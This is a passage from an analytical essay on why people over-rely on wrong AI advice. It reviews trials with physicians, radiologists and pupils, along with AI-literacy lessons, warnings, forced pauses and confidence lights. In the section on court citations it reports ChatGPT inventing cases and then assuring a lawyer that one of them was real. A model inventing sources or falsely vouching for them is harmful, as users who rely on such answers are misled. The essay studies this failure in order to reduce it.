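The scores are averages over all six cases, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the errors didn't affect scores on the three cases with sound recommendations, the adjusted drop on the other three was about 28 points. If they also didn't affect physicians who never consulted ChatGPT, the drop among those who did was about 40 points. But physicians who noticed an error may have started to doubt the sound recommendations too, in which case part of the drop came from under-reliance.

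The trial does not show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it. Physicians without training might have done worse.

That trial also had no group without ChatGPT, but *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial in Pakistan that had one. Physicians trained to use language models scored 71.4% when they had access to one and 42.6% when they had only conventional resources. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so on average they would have scored higher if they had followed it more closely.

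The rough calculation above implies that physicians in the first trial scored about 57% on the flawed cases alone, well above the 42.6% from the second trial. A wrong recommendation is unlikely to have helped that much, so the first trial's cases were probably easier, or the flawed recommendations still contained a good deal of useful material. Comparing the first trial's 73.3% with the second's 42.6% therefore isn't enough to conclude that an assistant with errors in half of its cases is still much better than none.

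### Knowing the subject and knowing about AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience in reading mammograms gave radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

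| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much more often than the least experienced, and were at least as accurate when the suggestion was right. They seem to have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, since a group that was only more suspicious would have been less accurate when the suggestion was right. But the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell by 37 points when the suggestion was wrong. They also had no general reason to doubt the system, which had just given them ten right answers in a row.

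A physician who has taken a course on AI may know that language models invent plausible findings and still have no way to tell whether a particular finding is invented.

### A four-minute lesson and a two-hour workshop

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. All read a general introduction to ChatGPT. Nineteen also read about how it generates text, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. This group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading. The pupils then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

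Overall, the pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong solutions. Those who had read the lesson accepted slightly fewer than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. They rejected significantly more of the right solutions, 36.8% compared with 19.1% in the other group.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, they worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The 76 pupils who had attended the workshop accepted fewer of the incomplete prompts than 40 pupils who had not, and about as many of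 the complete ones.

The table puts the two studies together. The last two columns are calculated from the groups' percentages with the formulas in the first section.

| Group | Bad suggestions accepted | Good suggestions accepted | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, introduction only | 55.9% | 80.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Estonia, lesson | 48.7% | 63.2% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| France, no workshop | 66.7% | 79.2% | 0.38 | −0.62 |
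| France, workshop | 51.5% | 74.4% | 0.62 | −0.35 |

Both lessons seem to have made pupils more cautious. Discrimination fell in Estonia and rose in France, but neither change is well established. The Estonian groups were very small, and Clerc and colleagues found no significant difference in d′ when they calculated it for each pupil (p = 0.15). They also assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The French pupils were also accepting prompts rather than false answers.

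I find the French study's second result more persuasive. Among pupils who had accepted an incomplete prompt, those who had taken the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, and the others 28%. The workshop had given pupils something to do when an answer seemed inadequate. Pupils who had not taken it tended to get worse results when they replaced a good prompt with their own.

The Estonian pupils also had difficulty finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong solution. They rejected wrong solutions 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times, or 32%. Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25% of the time.

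Other short lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and one by Chiang and Yin in which a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. The Estonian text may have been poor, since pupils who read it did not feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than those who read only the introduction.

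### Instructions to be sceptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether distrust itself is useful. Participants classified geometric shapes or judged whether images were real or AI-generated, with advice that got worse during part of the experiment. The researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice.

The instruction did not improve performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318, the research centre behind the study. It hardly affected how people used the advice, so it seems to have changed neither their discrimination nor their threshold by much. People did trust the AI less as its errors increased, and their trust did not fully recover when it improved. Likewise, the engineering students in the space-capsule simulation learned more from one early false diagnosis than other participants did from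 being told to verify.

Warnings on chatbots have also worked poorly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to an AI's errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a study by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues found that drawing attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims.

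By contrast, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports a benefit from warnings. In one of its experiments, 93% of people who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, 24.4% and 20.5%. Remembering that there were errors is also easier than catching one as it happens, and the warning may have prompted some people to say they had noticed errors.

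### What a warning can change

A small calculation shows why general warnings have so little to offer. By Bayes' rule, a user's belief in an answer after reading it depends on two things:

odds that it is right = odds before reading × (chance that a right answer reads like this ÷ chance that a wrong one does)

A general warning changes only the user's odds that an answer is right before reading it. If a user thought an assistant was right 95% of the time and a warning lowers that estimate to 80%, the starting odds fall from 19:1 to 4:1 for every answer. Each answer becomes less believable, but their ranking stays the same, so the threshold for accepting an answer rises and d′ doesn't change.

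A warning can still indirectly help users tell correct answers from wrong ones, by persuading them to check. Under the rule in the first section, with a $400 loss and a check that catches 80% of errors, checking is worth up to $16 to a user who thinks the assistant is right 95% of the time, and up to $64 to one who thinks it is right 80% of the time. A warning that lowers a user's confidence from 95% to 80% therefore makes a $30 check worthwhile. It makes no difference if the check costs $5, because that was already worth paying, or if the check would not reveal the error.

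This explanation fits the results reasonably well. The only way to check a solution to a maths puzzle was to solve the puzzle, and many of the Estonian pupils couldn't. The people classifying images could check their answers only by looking again at images they had already seen. On this account, warnings should be most useful to people who have a quick, reliable check available but wouldn't otherwise use it.

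### Invented court citations

A warning that AI makes mistakes should work especially well on lawyers who cite cases. A language model can invent a case complete with a name, court, date and page number, but anyone with access to a legal database can find out within minutes that it doesn't exist. If looking up a citation takes $25 of a lawyer's time and filing an invented one would cost $5,000, the check is worth making whenever the chance that the citation is invented is above 0.5%.

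Lawyers have still filed invented citations. Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned them, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that judges treat the false citations as failures of professional verification rather than excusable errors by a tool. In Moffatt's case, by contrast, the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to verify what the airline's chatbot said. The difference is reasonable, because clients pay lawyers partly to check citations.

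In a well-known New York case from 2023, the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had supplied was real, and it answered that it was. This check had almost no chance of finding the error, because it relied on the same model that had invented the case.

Few lawyers can now be unaware that AI invents citations. Some have filed invented citations again even after a court sanctioned them. Ignorance cannot explain those cases, because a sanction is a specific, personal warning. Perhaps the lawyers were short of time, assumed a colleague had checked, or had decided that this particular tool was safe. People can accept a general warning and still believe that it doesn't apply to the answer they are reading.

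It is hard to say how common the error is. The usual source for counts is the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. But a case can enter it only after somebody has caught the error and a court has written about it, so it leaves out invented citations that nobody looked up and those that lawyers deleted before filing. Its growth could reflect more careless lawyers, more lawyers using AI or more judges checking, and the count alone can't separate these causes.

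An invented case is also one of the easier errors to catch, because an opposing lawyer has good reason to look it up. A real case that does not support the argument is harder to catch, because someone has to read it. Most people who use a chatbot have no opponent checking their work.

### Making people think before they accept

An interface can make people think when telling them to is not enough. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions, which Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) define as interventions that compel users to engage with a task before they can proceed. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking a model's answers about food science, lists three kinds: delaying the answer, asking for the user's own judgement first, and prompting the user to consider risks and alternatives.

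Much of this work starts from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people made decisions about nutrition with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Cognitive forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which is a problem for any company that wants customers to keep using its assistant.

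The results from the Estonian pupils give a reason to doubt that slowing people down improves their judgement, although nobody made these pupils slow down. Those who took longer over wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but those who took longer over right solutions also rejected more of them (0.35). The extra time may not have caused either result, since pupils who found the puzzles confusing may have been both slow and doubtful. Still, one would expect this pattern if a pause mainly gives people time to have doubts.

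*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), by Bo and colleagues, compared three interventions for chatbot users on law-school admission problems and numerical estimates: a disclaimer reminding people to verify the advice, highlighting on parts of the answer, and advice that implied an answer but left users to work it out. Puppart and Aru report that the disclaimer reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Across the three interventions, however, over-reliance fell without a general improvement in how appropriately people relied on the advice, so some of the caution must have led users away from right answers.

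Forcing also takes time on every answer, including the right ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a 30-second pause leads a user to catch one in five of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. Over 100 answers, the pauses add up to 50 minutes. If 30 of the answers are errors of this kind, the user catches six of them, or one for about every eight minutes of pausing. If only one is, catching an error takes more than four hours of pausing on average.

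*VArify* raises another limitation: cognitive forcing encourages reflection but does not show people where the failure is. This matters for long instructions, because a user who pauses before a ten-step procedure may spend the pause on the steps that are easiest to confirm.

Ghosh and colleagues are interested in the plan that an AI system presents before it carries out a request, where this problem is especially acute. A plan lets the user object before anything happens. But it is also a finished proposal, like the computer's route around the storms, and pilots who already had a route saw little need to examine each leg. A forcing function could make up for that by having the user answer a question about a particular step, such as what assumptions it depends on, instead of just deciding whether to go ahead.

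### Directing attention to the doubtful answer

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy that signals which recommendations might be wrong. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. In half of the trial, the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The researchers averaged the ratings from three models from different families.

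Physicians shown both the benchmark figure and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light is the more likely source of the benefit because it differs between cases, which can help physicians judge which recommendation to doubt. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it works like a general warning or reassurance. This explanation is an inference, because the trial always presented the two together.

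The gain is also an average over cases where the AI's recommendation was right and cases where it was wrong. Physicians might have rejected more of the wrong recommendations, followed more of the right ones, or both. Any added distrust of right recommendations did not cancel out the benefit, which is more than most warnings have achieved. Reading a coloured light probably took physicians little time, but the method requires running three more models on every case.

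I expect the lights to work less well in a real hospital. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations by hand, so three other models were unlikely to make the same mistakes. When an error arises naturally, models trained on much the same text may share it, and the light would then be green. Physicians who had come to depend on the lights might then do worse than physicians without them.

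A chatbot can also display its own uncertainty, and the amount of detail affects what people do with it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could verify a model's answers by opening links or searching the internet. With a display that showed uncertainty for the output as a whole, they checked less when the model was right than when it was wrong. This is desirable because it directs people's time to the wrong answers. The study also found that the display with higher agreement between users and the model did not necessarily reduce checking. People can check an answer and then accept it, so agreement alone is a poor measure of how careful they were.

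Specific warnings need no extra models. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which describing the kinds of input on which an AI tended to fail improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three domains. Chiang and Yin's text about unfamiliar data was also a specific warning. In the odds calculation above, such a warning lowers the starting odds for only some answers, so it can help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones where a general warning can't. But somebody has to know where the assistant fails, and the list goes out of date whenever the developer changes the model.

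Another possibility is to watch the user instead of the answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), a paper for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, Liu and colleagues looked for visible signs of over-reliance. They planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's replies during three tasks. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival in a harsh environment, summarised a science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The right source for checking the replies was common sense in the first task, the article in the second and an internet search in the third.

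The researchers examined behaviour such as copying and pasting, how thoroughly people took in the task, and how often they went back to the chatbot. If signs like these can identify over-reliance while it is happening, an assistant could interrupt only the users who show them, without slowing down the others. But copying a right answer without much thought looks the same as copying a wrong one. An interruption triggered by copying alone would therefore be another general warning, shown to people who copy a lot whether or not the answers they copy are right.
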